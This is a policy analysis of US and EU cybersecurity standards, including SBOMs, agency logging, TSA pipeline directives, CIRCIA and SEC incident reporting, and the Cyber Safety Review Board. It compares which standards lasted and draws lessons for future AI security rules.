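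Log4j was a strong argument for SBOMs but did not test them, because few organisations could do such a search in 2021. There seems to be no reliable count of those that did. The Commerce Department had published its minimum requirements for SBOMs only that July. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden's order had created, investigated the flaw and reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to it. The board thought SBOMs were promising but not yet good enough, partly because they described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers.

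### How accurate the lists are

Tools for making SBOMs are now free and easy to find, but their results often differ. Wang and colleagues ran six popular open-source tools on 3,287 software projects written mainly in C or C++, Java and Python, first using the tools' October 2024 versions and again a year later. The two rounds produced 55,444 SBOMs.

The researchers compared two tools by dividing the number of packages both found by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 100 packages, another lists 40, and 10 appear on both lists, the agreement is 10%. Average agreement in the 2024 round was between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the language. Later versions of the tools had the same basic problems, and their results often differed from those of earlier versions.

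The measure makes the tools look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts differences in scope as disagreement. A tool that correctly lists 20 direct components scores only 10% against one that correctly lists those 20 and the 180 components inside them. Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on standards that don't clearly define what an SBOM should include. Buyers face a similar problem either way, since two honest suppliers can describe the same software very differently.

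The researchers also checked 100 Python projects by hand to see what they contained. The tools were mediocre at finding packages, and they got fewer than 20% of the licences right. About 74% of the 660 packages in the hand-checked set had no explicit version number in the project. In an emergency like Log4j, the version determines whether a product is vulnerable. A supplier can avoid some of these errors by making the SBOM while it builds the product, when it can see which versions go in. Wang and colleagues scanned source code, so their results may not apply to SBOMs made that way.

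### Many producers, few users

Companies are producing far more SBOMs than they were in 2021. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025 for its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). Of these, 78% had started to adopt SBOMs, though 44% were still at the pilot or limited stage and only 9% had a mature, fully automated system. About 74% had at least partly automated the creation of an SBOM for each release.

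Buyers were getting much less out of SBOMs. Some 39% of organisations said they never received SBOMs with the commercial software they bought, another 39% said they rarely did, and only 2% said they always did. Just 10% required SBOMs in their supplier contracts. Two-thirds reported a moderate or significant gap between producing SBOMs and using them, and most did not know whether or how their organisation used the ones it had.

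These figures probably overstate adoption in the wider economy. About two-thirds of the respondents worked for organisations with more than 250 employees, and most expected a new European law on SBOMs to affect them directly. People who answer a survey about SBOMs are also likely to know more about them than people who don't.

Even so, SBOMs show signs of real use. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities was the main use for 29% of respondents, compared with 19% for meeting regulations. Some 42% regarded SBOMs as a defensive necessity, while 28% called them a mandatory burden, a share that rose to 36% in large organisations. SBOMs are therefore more useful than the attestation form, which customers filed without reading, because a supplier's own engineers can use an SBOM even if no customer asks for it.

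### Optional for agencies, compulsory for market entry

The US government never required all its agencies to demand SBOMs. Young's memorandum let each agency decide whether to ask for them, and Vought's still does. For cloud services, Vought advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the system actually running. The change in January 2026 therefore made little formal difference to SBOMs, although suppliers may take them less seriously now that the government has withdrawn the wider programme.

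The Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medical devices can go on sale in the United States, has a much stronger rule. A law Congress passed in December 2022 requires companies to include an SBOM in their applications to sell new internet-connected devices. Since October 2023, the agency has been able to turn away applications without one. Device makers have a lot to lose from a delay, so they have a reason to produce an SBOM even if hospitals don't ask for one.

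The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will apply a similar condition to most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. From December 2027, when the act becomes fully applicable, manufacturers must produce an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, keep it up to date and use it to handle vulnerabilities. National authorities can demand to see it and order products off the market. Fines for breaking the act's main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

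Two years before the act's full requirements took effect, 43% of respondents to ENISA's survey said the act had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools, and 29% reported a moderate influence. Most certificate authorities, by contrast, waited until the last month before Chrome's first deadline, perhaps because adding timestamps was a smaller job.

But manufacturers could still treat the European rule as paperwork. They have to list only top-level components, so the SBOM for the insurer's claims program could leave out Log4j and still comply. They also don't have to give the SBOM to customers and can keep it in a technical file until an official asks for it, much like the ministry archive in the hospital example. The main safeguard is the separate duty to find and fix vulnerabilities. Manufacturers will need accurate and fairly deep SBOMs for their own use if authorities enforce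 that duty, but a poor list will pass if authorities check only that the file exists.

### Controls inside the agencies

The remaining mandates applied to the agencies' own systems. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Endpoint monitoring is software on each computer that watches for suspicious behaviour, alerts the security team and can often cut the machine off from the network. Logs record events such as logins and file changes, and investigators need them to work out where an intruder has been.

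| Control | Progress | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Fully deployed at 13 agencies, out of dozens | 2022 |
| Endpoint monitoring | At least 80% coverage at 16 of 23 agencies | August 2023 |
| Logging | Required level reached at 3 of 23 agencies | August 2023 |

The login figure comes from PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a report on a House hearing held a year after Biden's order, where members of Congress complained about slow progress. The deadline had been November 2021. The figure is early and unaudited, so it is weak evidence of the situation today.

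The other two figures come from GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023). All 23 civilian agencies in that audit had begun to install endpoint monitoring, although they reported the coverage themselves. But 17 were at the lowest level for logging, which the budget office called "not effective", and three more had reached only the basic level. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully meet the logging rules. In May 2026, nearly three years after the deadline, GAO had not closed any of those recommendations.

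The gap between monitoring and logging is informative because the same order imposed both on the same agencies, and neither mandate carried a fine. Agencies could buy endpoint monitoring as a finished product, but for logging they had to collect records from many systems, some of them old, and pay to store those records. The budget office's 2021 rules required agencies to keep logs searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and had technical trouble with logging. However, the logging target was also stricter. An agency could meet the monitoring target with a fifth of its computers still uncovered, but it had to satisfy every logging requirement to reach the top level.

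### Why these controls could outlast the forms

Trump's order of June 2025 deleted Biden's plan to check suppliers' attestations but kept, with small edits, his plan to give CISA access to data from agencies' endpoint monitoring. CISA would use the data to look for intruders attacking several agencies at once. Both plans came from the same Biden document, so partisan dislike of his policies does not easily explain why Trump kept only one of them.

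One likely reason is that agencies themselves benefit from the controls. An agency that stops an intruder protects its files and its officials' reputations, while a supplier's form gave it very little to act on. The controls also work automatically once the tools are in place. A login system rejects a stolen password every time, and monitoring software raises an alert without waiting for an annual review.

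Logs can reveal an intrusion if somebody reads them. In June 2023 the State Department's security team discovered that intruders were reading the department's email, after an alert the team had written flagged unusual log entries. Microsoft, which ran the email service, charged extra for those logs at the time, so customers who had not paid for them could not have made the same discovery. The intruders had also broken into the email of other organisations, including the Commerce Department.

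The budget office treated logging very differently from attestation. In May 2026 it rescinded the 2021 logging memorandum but replaced it the same day with a new mandate. Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that the old rules had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that storing vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved too expensive for most of them. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

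The new rules also measure whether agencies use their logs. To reach level 3 of the new scale, an agency must have logs that trigger usable alerts for at least 70% of the activities on a required list, such as changes to users' privileges. Staff must also test and adjust those alerts routinely. The old mandate put more weight on what agencies collected and how long they kept it. The new rules are inconsistent about searchable logs, since level 3 requires only three months of them while the minimum requirements set six.

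Vought gave CISA 90 days to publish a technical guide, and agencies have 320 days after that to reach level 3. If CISA published on time, the agencies' deadline will fall in July 2027. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing it, and 20 of the 23 agencies missed the previous deadline.

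## The Colonial Pipeline shutdown and incident reporting rules

On May 7, 2021, five months after FireEye discovered the SolarWinds operation, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipeline carry almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. A criminal group, DarkSide, had entered Colonial's office network with the password to an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. The group copied company data and then ran ransomware, software that scrambles files until the victim pays for a key.

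Investigators found no sign the intruders had reached the equipment controlling the pumps and valves. Colonial itself shut the pipeline because it feared the ransomware would spread to that equipment. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin and began restarting the pipeline on May 12. By then thousands of filling stations in the Southeast had run out of petrol.

The attack exposed two gaps in federal law. No binding rules covered the security of pipeline computers, and nothing required Colonial to tell the government about the attack. Marotta and Madnick, in *Regulating Cyber Incidents*, argue that unclear rules let the company avoid reporting, but Colonial did call the FBI within hours. CISA, the agency responsible for warning other companies, heard about the attack from the FBI, not from Colonial.

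The government responded with security orders for pipelines and with new duties to report incidents. It issued the orders within weeks, but the main reporting rule was still unfinished in November 2026.

### Emergency orders for pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport checkpoints, is also responsible for pipeline security. In 2007, Congress authorised it to regulate pipelines, but it chose voluntary guidelines instead, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. It did not track which companies followed them.

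TSA can issue emergency orders without asking for public comment. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) describes how TSA used that power. An order issued on May 27, 2021, required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator who could be reached at any time, and look for gaps in their own security. A second order, issued on July 19, added many specific technical measures, a plan for keeping fuel moving during an attack, and a yearly review by an outside party.

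The second order caused most of the trouble. Five weeks later, seven oil and gas trade associations (AFPM, AGA, AOPL, API, APGA, INGAA, and GPA Midstream, 2021) told TSA that its deadlines could force operators to choose between obeying the order and running their pipelines safely. TSA had not answered many of their technical questions. Some operators were guessing whether the order covered their finance and personnel networks. Operators could propose alternative measures, but they did not know how TSA would judge them or what would happen if a deadline passed while they waited for a decision. TSA's administrator had told the Senate that undisclosed intelligence about threats justified the hurry, and the associations complained that most operators had not seen it.

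Trade associations object to most new mandates, so the letter alone is weak evidence that the order was bad. But some security specialists also disliked the order. Alrich (2021), who blogs about security rules for power companies, read a redacted copy and called it "a big step backwards". Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, said TSA had "screwed this up", according to The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*.

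TSA's order required operators to reset the passwords on all their industrial systems within a fairly short time. Software can do this overnight in an office, but a pipeline may have thousands of controllers, some of them old, spread over hundreds of sites, and a mistake can stop the flow of fuel. SecurityWeek's *Updated TSA Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements Offer More Flexibility* describes critics' view that TSA had applied rules meant for office computers to industrial equipment. So many operators asked for workarounds or more time that their requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team.

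### The 2022 rewrite

TSA began to retreat within months. It relaxed the deadlines for installing software updates in December 2021, and in May 2022 it gave operators 24 hours to report an incident instead of 12. In July 2022 it replaced the list of measures with four outcomes that operators had to achieve:

1. The pipeline can keep running safely if an intruder takes over the office network.
2. Unauthorised people cannot get into critical systems.
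3. The operator continuously monitors those systems and detects threats.
4. The operator installs security updates in good time, starting with those that matter most.

The first outcome addressed what had happened at Colonial, where a problem in the office network had stopped the flow of fuel. Each operator now wrote a plan for achieving the outcomes, which TSA had to approve. For passwords, the plan needed only a reset schedule. An operator with old controllers could leave them in place and put a secure gateway in front of them. TSA had already approved a similar setup for a large operator with more than 5,000 industrial devices at over 750 sites, according to the head of Xage, a security company.

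TSA kept the aims of the 2021 order and changed the methods, which suggests that haste had harmed the technical details more than the goals. Kingdon's account offers an explanation, since TSA had no tested rules for industrial equipment when Colonial shut down and used what was available. Public comments that might have shown the poor fit came only after the order had taken effect. The faults were fairly easy to fix because the order expired after a year and TSA had to reconsider it, but in a permanent rule they could have lasted much longer.

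The rewrite also gave TSA more work, because judging whether a plan will keep a pipeline running during an attack takes more skill than checking whether a company has reset its passwords. The old measures stayed in force for each operator until TSA approved its plan, and TSA had no deadline for doing so.

TSA had struggled to check compliance even before that. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that several critical operators had missed at least one requirement of the second order and that TSA had not made sure they complied on time, according to the news site HSToday. Some of those requirements may have been impractical. The inspector general still expected the orders to strengthen security, but the Government Accountability Office found in January 2024 that they did not match leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them, according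 to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*.

### A temporary rule that keeps being renewed

In 2022 TSA said it intended to propose a permanent rule within a year, but the proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), took more than two years to appear. The rule would cover about 293 operators of pipelines, railways and buses, including 115 pipeline facilities or systems, and would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. Most operators would need a TSA-approved security programme, but bus companies would only have to report incidents. TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* (2026).

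Meanwhile, TSA has kept renewing its emergency orders. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) records that a new version of the second order took effect in May 2025, and a TSA notice in January 2026 provided for its requirements to continue. Pipeline operators have spent over four years under security rules that TSA wrote to last one year. The orders have lasted longer than the attestation form for software suppliers, which went through ordinary procedures and had a much larger bureaucracy behind it. One likely reason is that TSA dealt with few companies and could change the parts that did not work.

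### The reporting law of 2022

Congress dealt with the other gap in March 2022 by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The SolarWinds and Colonial attacks had built support for it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few weeks earlier made it seem more urgent. Companies that provide essential services, from hospitals to water systems, would have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

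Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law would cover, so it did not take effect at once. CISA's April 2024 proposal would require companies to report incidents that, for example, seriously disrupted their services or let an intruder into their industrial controls. If a company failed to report, CISA could request information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the Attorney General.

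CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,000 organisations, more than a thousand times as many as TSA's proposal, and cost them $1.4 billion over 11 years. That averages about $400 per organisation per year, but the average leaves out large companies' main complaint, which was having to report the same attack several times. The federal government already had dozens of reporting requirements in force or planned. A port terminal with a pipeline could have to report an attack to the Coast Guard "without delay", to CISA within 24 hours under TSA's proposed rule, and to CISA again within 72 hours under CIRCIA, using different definitions of an incident.

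CISA's proposal would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already sent a similar report to another agency and the two agencies had a formal agreement to share it. Critics in Congress and industry thought CISA had defined "similar" so strictly that few existing reports would qualify. Many commenters also wanted the rule to cover fewer companies.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and held more meetings with industry in 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also attributes some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. Two days earlier, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) had reported that officials had worked hard to fit the rule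 to existing requirements. Nobody outside the government could check this, because the text was still secret, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still under review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

TSA rushed out its order without consultation and had to rewrite it within a year. CISA spent years consulting on CIRCIA, which had still not produced one compulsory report more than four and a half years after Congress passed it. When a regulator has to act quickly, a short order with an expiry date may be the better choice, as long as someone fixes its problems when it expires.

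### Four days to tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, finished its reporting rule much sooner. It proposed the rule in March 2022, the month CIRCIA became law, and adopted it in July 2023. Public companies had to disclose a "material" incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

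| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline orders | Incidents at critical pipelines | 24 hours after the operator identifies one | CISA, in confidence |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Serious incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours after a reasonable belief, or 24 hours after payment | CISA, in confidence |
| SEC rule | Incidents important to investors | Four business days after the company decides an incident is material | The public |
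| State breach laws | Exposure of personal data | Varies by state | The people affected |

The SEC's deadline gives companies more time than it appears to, because it runs from when the company decides that the incident is material. Suppose a power company finds an intruder in its control systems at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Under CIRCIA, its report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If its lawyers took three weeks to conclude that the incident mattered to investors, the public might not learn of it from the SEC filing for almost four weeks. The SEC told companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but Marotta and Madnick note that the analysis can take weeks and its result is partly subjective. A company can also decide that an attack is too small to matter to its investors, even though the same method could ruin a smaller firm.

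The two rules serve different readers. An investor wants to know what an attack will cost, while a security engineer at another company wants to know how the intruder got in. A public filing that described the intrusion in enough detail to help the engineer could also help other attackers. CIRCIA's reports are confidential partly for this reason, so other companies learn from them only if CISA shares what they contain.

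### What reporting has changed

*Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is one of the few attempts to find out whether such rules work. Nate Low, a law student, interviewed more than a dozen security chiefs, lawyers, officials and other specialists for it in the summer of 2024. All agreed that the SEC's rule had made company boards pay more attention to security. Three lawyers said more companies were bringing in experts to lead their boards through hours-long simulated attacks. One security chief had used the rule to win a bigger budget.

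Low found no evidence that the rules had made companies in general spend more on security itself, as opposed to compliance. Another security chief said questions from auditors, lawyers and the board had taken up a lot of the security team's time. Interviewees also said companies reported too much, because nobody wanted to commit to a definition of "material". The SEC had noticed this too, and in May 2024 one of its officials asked companies to use a different section of the form for incidents that were not material.

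These interviews are limited evidence because the sample was small, the SEC's rule was less than a year old, and Low was an intern at Chainguard, which sells software security. They are more useful for showing how a disclosure rule can affect a company than for measuring how often it does.

Breach notification laws offer better data because American states adopted them at different times. These laws require a company to tell people when it has exposed their personal information. Colonial sent such notices to 5,810 people in August 2021. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states followed after 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals.

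Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these differences in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They took the number of identity thefts that consumers in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and compared the change in states that had adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states, such as California's large population, and of national trends that affect every state equally.

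They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect, so the result depended on the later data. The measure is also imperfect because many victims never complain to the government. A breach notice may also prompt some people to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

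A 6.1% reduction is small for a law that nearly every state adopted, but it is better evidence of a benefit than most of the standards that followed SolarWinds have. The laws could work without any government analysis, because someone who receives a notice can freeze their credit or watch their bank account, and a company may improve its security to avoid sending one.

### Turning reports into warnings

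A confidential report to CISA has no such direct effect. One hospital's report of an attack helps protect other hospitals only if somebody studies it and passes on a warning. In this respect CIRCIA resembles the filing rule in the hospital example, where suppliers sent accurate lists to an archive that nobody read.

The reports could be very valuable if agencies analyze them well. Engineers have catalogued more than 200,000 software flaws, far more than any company can fix, but Marotta and Madnick point out that ransomware groups exploit only a tiny share of them. If victims report which flaws the attackers used, an agency can tell everyone else what to fix first. In 2021, CISA began publishing a list of flaws known to be under attack and ordered federal agencies to fix them by set dates. TSA's incident reporting order also lets TSA and CISA look for trends in pipeline operators' reports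 and issue warnings that do not name the victim.

Analysing incident reports takes staff. Low's interviewees thought CISA would need substantial funding to study the reports, help victims and send warnings quickly enough to be useful. One said that large companies often knew about a threat before CISA's alert arrived. Low also cites NIST, which fell thousands of entries behind in analysing newly reported software flaws in 2024. As a result, security teams did not get the details they relied on to set priorities.

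CISA may lack the capacity to carry out the CIRCIA rule. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was still trying to rebuild its workforce while it finished the rule. The same month, Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, reported that CISA was withdrawing some services for the companies the rule would cover. With 316,000 organisations covered, a narrower rule might produce better warnings if it meant CISA received only as many reports as its staff could read.

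CISA has at least made the reports easier to compare. In November 2026 it introduced a form that records the type of attack and describes the intruder's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a common vocabulary for attack methods. This should help analysts recognize when separate incidents belong to the same campaign. Reporting rules for AI developers will also need common terms and people to read the reports.

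### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Some incidents need a closer investigation than a reporting form allows. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and it publishes what it finds. Biden's 2021 order created the Cyber Safety Review Board to do something similar for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security convened the board, whose members came from federal agencies and private companies.

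The board was much weaker than the body it was modeled on. It could not fine anyone or force a company to hand over documents, and Congress did not grant it the subpoena powers the Biden administration requested. It also had limited control over its agenda. Biden ordered it to begin with SolarWinds, but the department assigned it the Log4j flaw instead, and the board never published an investigation of SolarWinds. Its private members worked in the industry it investigated, so some had to step aside when a case involved a competitor.

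Even so, the board's April 2024 report on Microsoft had visible effects. It examined a theft of government email that the State Department had discovered in its logs in June 2023. The intruders had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge proof that they had logged in, much as DigiNotar's intruder had forged certificates. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing keys of that type after a replacement caused an outage in 2021.

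The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the key leaked, but it later told the board it had no evidence for that explanation. The board's repeated questions got Microsoft to correct its public account, though only in March 2024. An ordinary incident report, filed within 72 hours, could not have uncovered the lack of evidence.

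A month after the board's report, Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the board had identified. Microsoft had started a security programme the previous November, so the board does not deserve all the credit. The company also had strong reasons to cooperate, because the federal government was both a victim and a major customer. A firm with less to lose could have refused to answer, and similar investigations of AI incidents could face the same problem.

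The board had a weak legal basis as well as weak powers. Unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress created, the Cyber Safety Review Board rested on a presidential order, and officials could remove all its members without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into several American phone companies, and never published a report on it.

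## What separated the standards that lasted from those that faded

The Cyber Safety Review Board ended because officials could dismiss its members without a vote. Few of the standards in the five security cases ended so abruptly, and many are still in use. Comparing them makes it possible to test whether tooling, a clear owner and enforcement explain why some lasted and others faded.

### Fifteen standards compared

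The first three scores in the table describe each standard when it took effect, and the other four describe what happened afterwards. For reach and correctness, "yes" means at least two-thirds and "no" means less than a third. A question mark means there is no good public evidence.

| Standard | Tooling | Owner | Enforcement | Reach | Correctness | Persistence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
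| Certificate Transparency, Chrome's 2018 rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-card liability shift, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAA checks by certificate authorities, 2017 | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| PCI DSS, 2005 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Pipeline security outcomes, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | ? | Yes | Partly |
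| Supplier attestation, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | ? | No | No |
| State breach notices, from 2003 | No | Yes | Partly | ? | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Pipeline list of measures, 2021 | No | Yes | Partly | ? | ? | No | ? |
| Endpoint monitoring in agencies, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Logging in agencies, 2021 | Partly | Yes | No | No | ? | Partly | Partly |
| DNSSEC order for .gov, 2008 | No | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly |
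| DNSSEC discounts, .nl and .se (voluntary) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Random ports, 2008 (voluntary) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Signed routes, RPKI (voluntary) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key pinning (voluntary) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Rules less than four years old are excluded unless the government has already withdrawn them. This leaves out the SEC's disclosure rule and the SBOM requirement for medical devices, as well as CIRCIA and the European SBOM rule, which are not yet in force. Multi-factor login in agencies is also excluded because the only figure is unaudited and from 2022.

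Some of the scores are debatable. Chip terminals and endpoint monitoring cost money, but they get a "yes" for tooling because buyers could get a finished product that handled most of the implementation. The DNSSEC discounts were small, but they count as enforced because a registrar lost one every time it left a name unsigned. PCI DSS gets a "no" for correctness based on Verizon's 2019 figure, the last complete count, though the 2023 data would also support a "partly". There is no count of resolvers using random ports, so that score relies on nearly every software maker having shipped them. Chip terminals (68% of storefronts) and signed routes (61%) fall on either side of the two-thirds line, so the difference in their reach scores means little.

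### Testing each explanation

Good tooling best distinguishes the standards that lasted from those that faded. All five standards with good tools lasted, and in each case people acted on the tools' output. But six of the other ten also lasted, so good tools are not essential.

Making a standard easy to adopt is not always enough. Holders of internet addresses could sign their routes through a registry's website for years before most of them did. HSTS, the instruction that makes browsers use only encrypted connections, takes about one line of configuration, yet *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) found it in only 38.2% of 5,982 server configurations that used encryption. The sample came from code repositories, so the rate on live websites may be different.

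Having a named owner made almost no difference to whether a standard lasted. Eight of the 11 standards with a named owner lasted, as did three of the four without one. The attestation form, the agency logging rules and the first pipeline list all had owners and deadlines, but none survived in its original form. People advising on new standards often recommend clear ownership anyway. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists clear ownership and measurable requirements among the marks of a successful AI security standard.

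Who owns the work seems to matter more than whether it has an owner. Certificate Transparency timestamps spread widely when certificate authorities did the work, but not when website administrators had to. A yes-or-no rating for ownership doesn't capture this difference, because an order that gives the work to the wrong party still gets a "yes."

All three standards with reliable enforcement lasted, as did four of the six with weak enforcement and four of the six with none. On these numbers, rarely imposed penalties were no more effective than no penalties. The reliable enforcement came from a browser maker, the card networks and two national domain registries. None of them was a government, although governments wrote most of the mandates that faded.

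### Standards with the same scores and different fates

Certificate Transparency and the chip-card rule are the only standards with good tools, a clear owner and reliable enforcement, and the only ones that pass every part of the test of success. Key pinning had none of the three and disappeared. Together, the three explanations fit these extreme cases well.

Scores for tooling, owner and enforcement predict poorly which standards will last when the scores fall in the middle of the range. CAA checks, PCI DSS, the 2022 pipeline rules and supplier attestation all have the same scores. The first three are still in force, but the government dropped supplier attestation in less than four years. State breach-notice laws and the 2021 pipeline list also have the same scores as each other, but the laws have lasted more than 20 years and the list lasted one.

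Attestation differs from the other three because nobody needed the suppliers' forms, which agencies put in a file. By contrast, a certificate authority has to read a CAA record to decide whether it may issue a certificate. Banks and card networks used PCI DSS results to set fees and fines, and TSA staff had to read a pipeline operator's plan before approving it.

This explanation risks being circular, because the definition of success already includes action on the output. To avoid this, one can ask before a rule takes effect whether it names somebody who needs the output to do their own job. Attestation would have failed this test in 2022, because the plan for CISA to check the forms came more than two years later.

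CAA records offer some evidence that adoption of a standard grows after others start using its output. Engineers standardised the records in 2013, but certificate authorities did not have to check them until September 2017. Amann and colleagues found about 3,000 domains with CAA records in April 2017 and about 113,000 that December, although nobody had required domain owners to publish them. Signed routes spread in a similar way after AT&T and other large networks began rejecting false routes. However, a few hosting companies could account for much of the rise in CAA records, and 113,000 was still a tiny share of all domains.

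The difference between breach notices and the first pipeline list is probably the risk of breaking something. A company that sends its customers a clumsy letter can still trade, but a rushed password reset could stop a pipeline. Fear of breaking something also held back key pinning and DNSSEC. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) points out that signing a domain cuts off some visitors even if the owner does everything right, because faults in those visitors' resolvers make them incompatible with DNSSEC.

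Better tools can reduce the risk of an outage but not always remove it. No software can help a site that has pinned a key and then lost it. This risk therefore deserves its own score, especially when the organisation that adopts the standard is the one that goes offline.

### Who pays and who benefits

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives a simple model of why useful security standards fail to spread. A user adopts a technology when the benefit of joining its group of adopters, *b(A)*, exceeds the user's cost, *c*. The benefit stays the same or grows as others join the group, *A*.

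Suppose a security standard costs each company $100 a year, and the benefit to a company is $2 for every other company that has adopted it. No company wants to go first, because it would pay $100 and get nothing back. Once more than 50 others have joined, each remaining company gains by joining too. A $50 fine for staying out lowers that tipping point to 25 companies, and so does a tool that halves the cost. With both the fine and the tool, adopting first costs a company no more than staying out.

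(Ozment and Schechter assume that each new adopter adds less than the one before, which changes the numbers but not the argument.)

The model helps explain why tooling and enforcement worked so well together, since tooling makes a standard easier to adopt and enforcement increases the benefit of adopting it. It also shows that the three scores leave out how much an organisation gains from a standard without outside pressure. Agencies installed endpoint monitoring without any threat of a fine because it protected their own computers. Random ports protected a resolver as soon as its operator installed the patch, whether or not anyone else did.

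Thaler and Aboba give multicast as an example of the opposite. It lets a sender transmit a video once and have the network copy it for each viewer. To work across the internet, it needed support from every router on the way, while the main benefit went to the applications at either end. Network operators had little reason to pay for it, and companies sent separate copies instead. A security standard can also spread without a mandate if it makes people's work easier. Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, conclude that administrators gave up telnet, an insecure way of controlling a distant computer, because its secure replacement, SSH, did the same job and was easier to use.

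Automatic compliance checks are mostly a part of enforcement rather than a separate factor, because they make penalties easy to apply and reliable. Browsers and card networks could check timestamps and chips automatically, while PCI DSS and attestation depended on a person stating that the rules had been followed. DNSSEC signatures are as easy for a machine to check as timestamps, but that has done little for DNSSEC in .com, where leaving a name unsigned carries no penalty.

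The cases therefore suggest adding three questions to the original three factors: whether the adopter benefits, whether adoption could cause an outage, and whether anyone needs the output.

### Could anyone have predicted the results?

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter predicted that DNSSEC would achieve "widespread adoption" among those who would benefit from it, though they did not say how soon. They counted on a US government mandate for its own agencies, subsidies for free software and new uses for signed records. The government issued the mandate in 2008, and the Department of Homeland Security was already paying for software, but in 2025 only about 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures.

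Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connections, and shops complied, but other websites did not follow. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, compared with 40 million .com names. A mandate for one group helps everyone else only if the group is large enough to pass a tipping point, and the federal government had only about 1,200 domains.

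Scoring the 15 standards at the start would have predicted their outcomes better than chance, but not very well. The scores favor the correct outcome for Certificate Transparency, chip cards and key pinning, and in the comparison of endpoint monitoring with logging. But they would have given attestation the same odds as PCI DSS. The breach laws would probably have scored too low to be expected to last, because they had no tools and weak enforcement. In 2012, signed routes would have scored well on little besides their tools, and the scores could not have included AT&T's decision seven years later.

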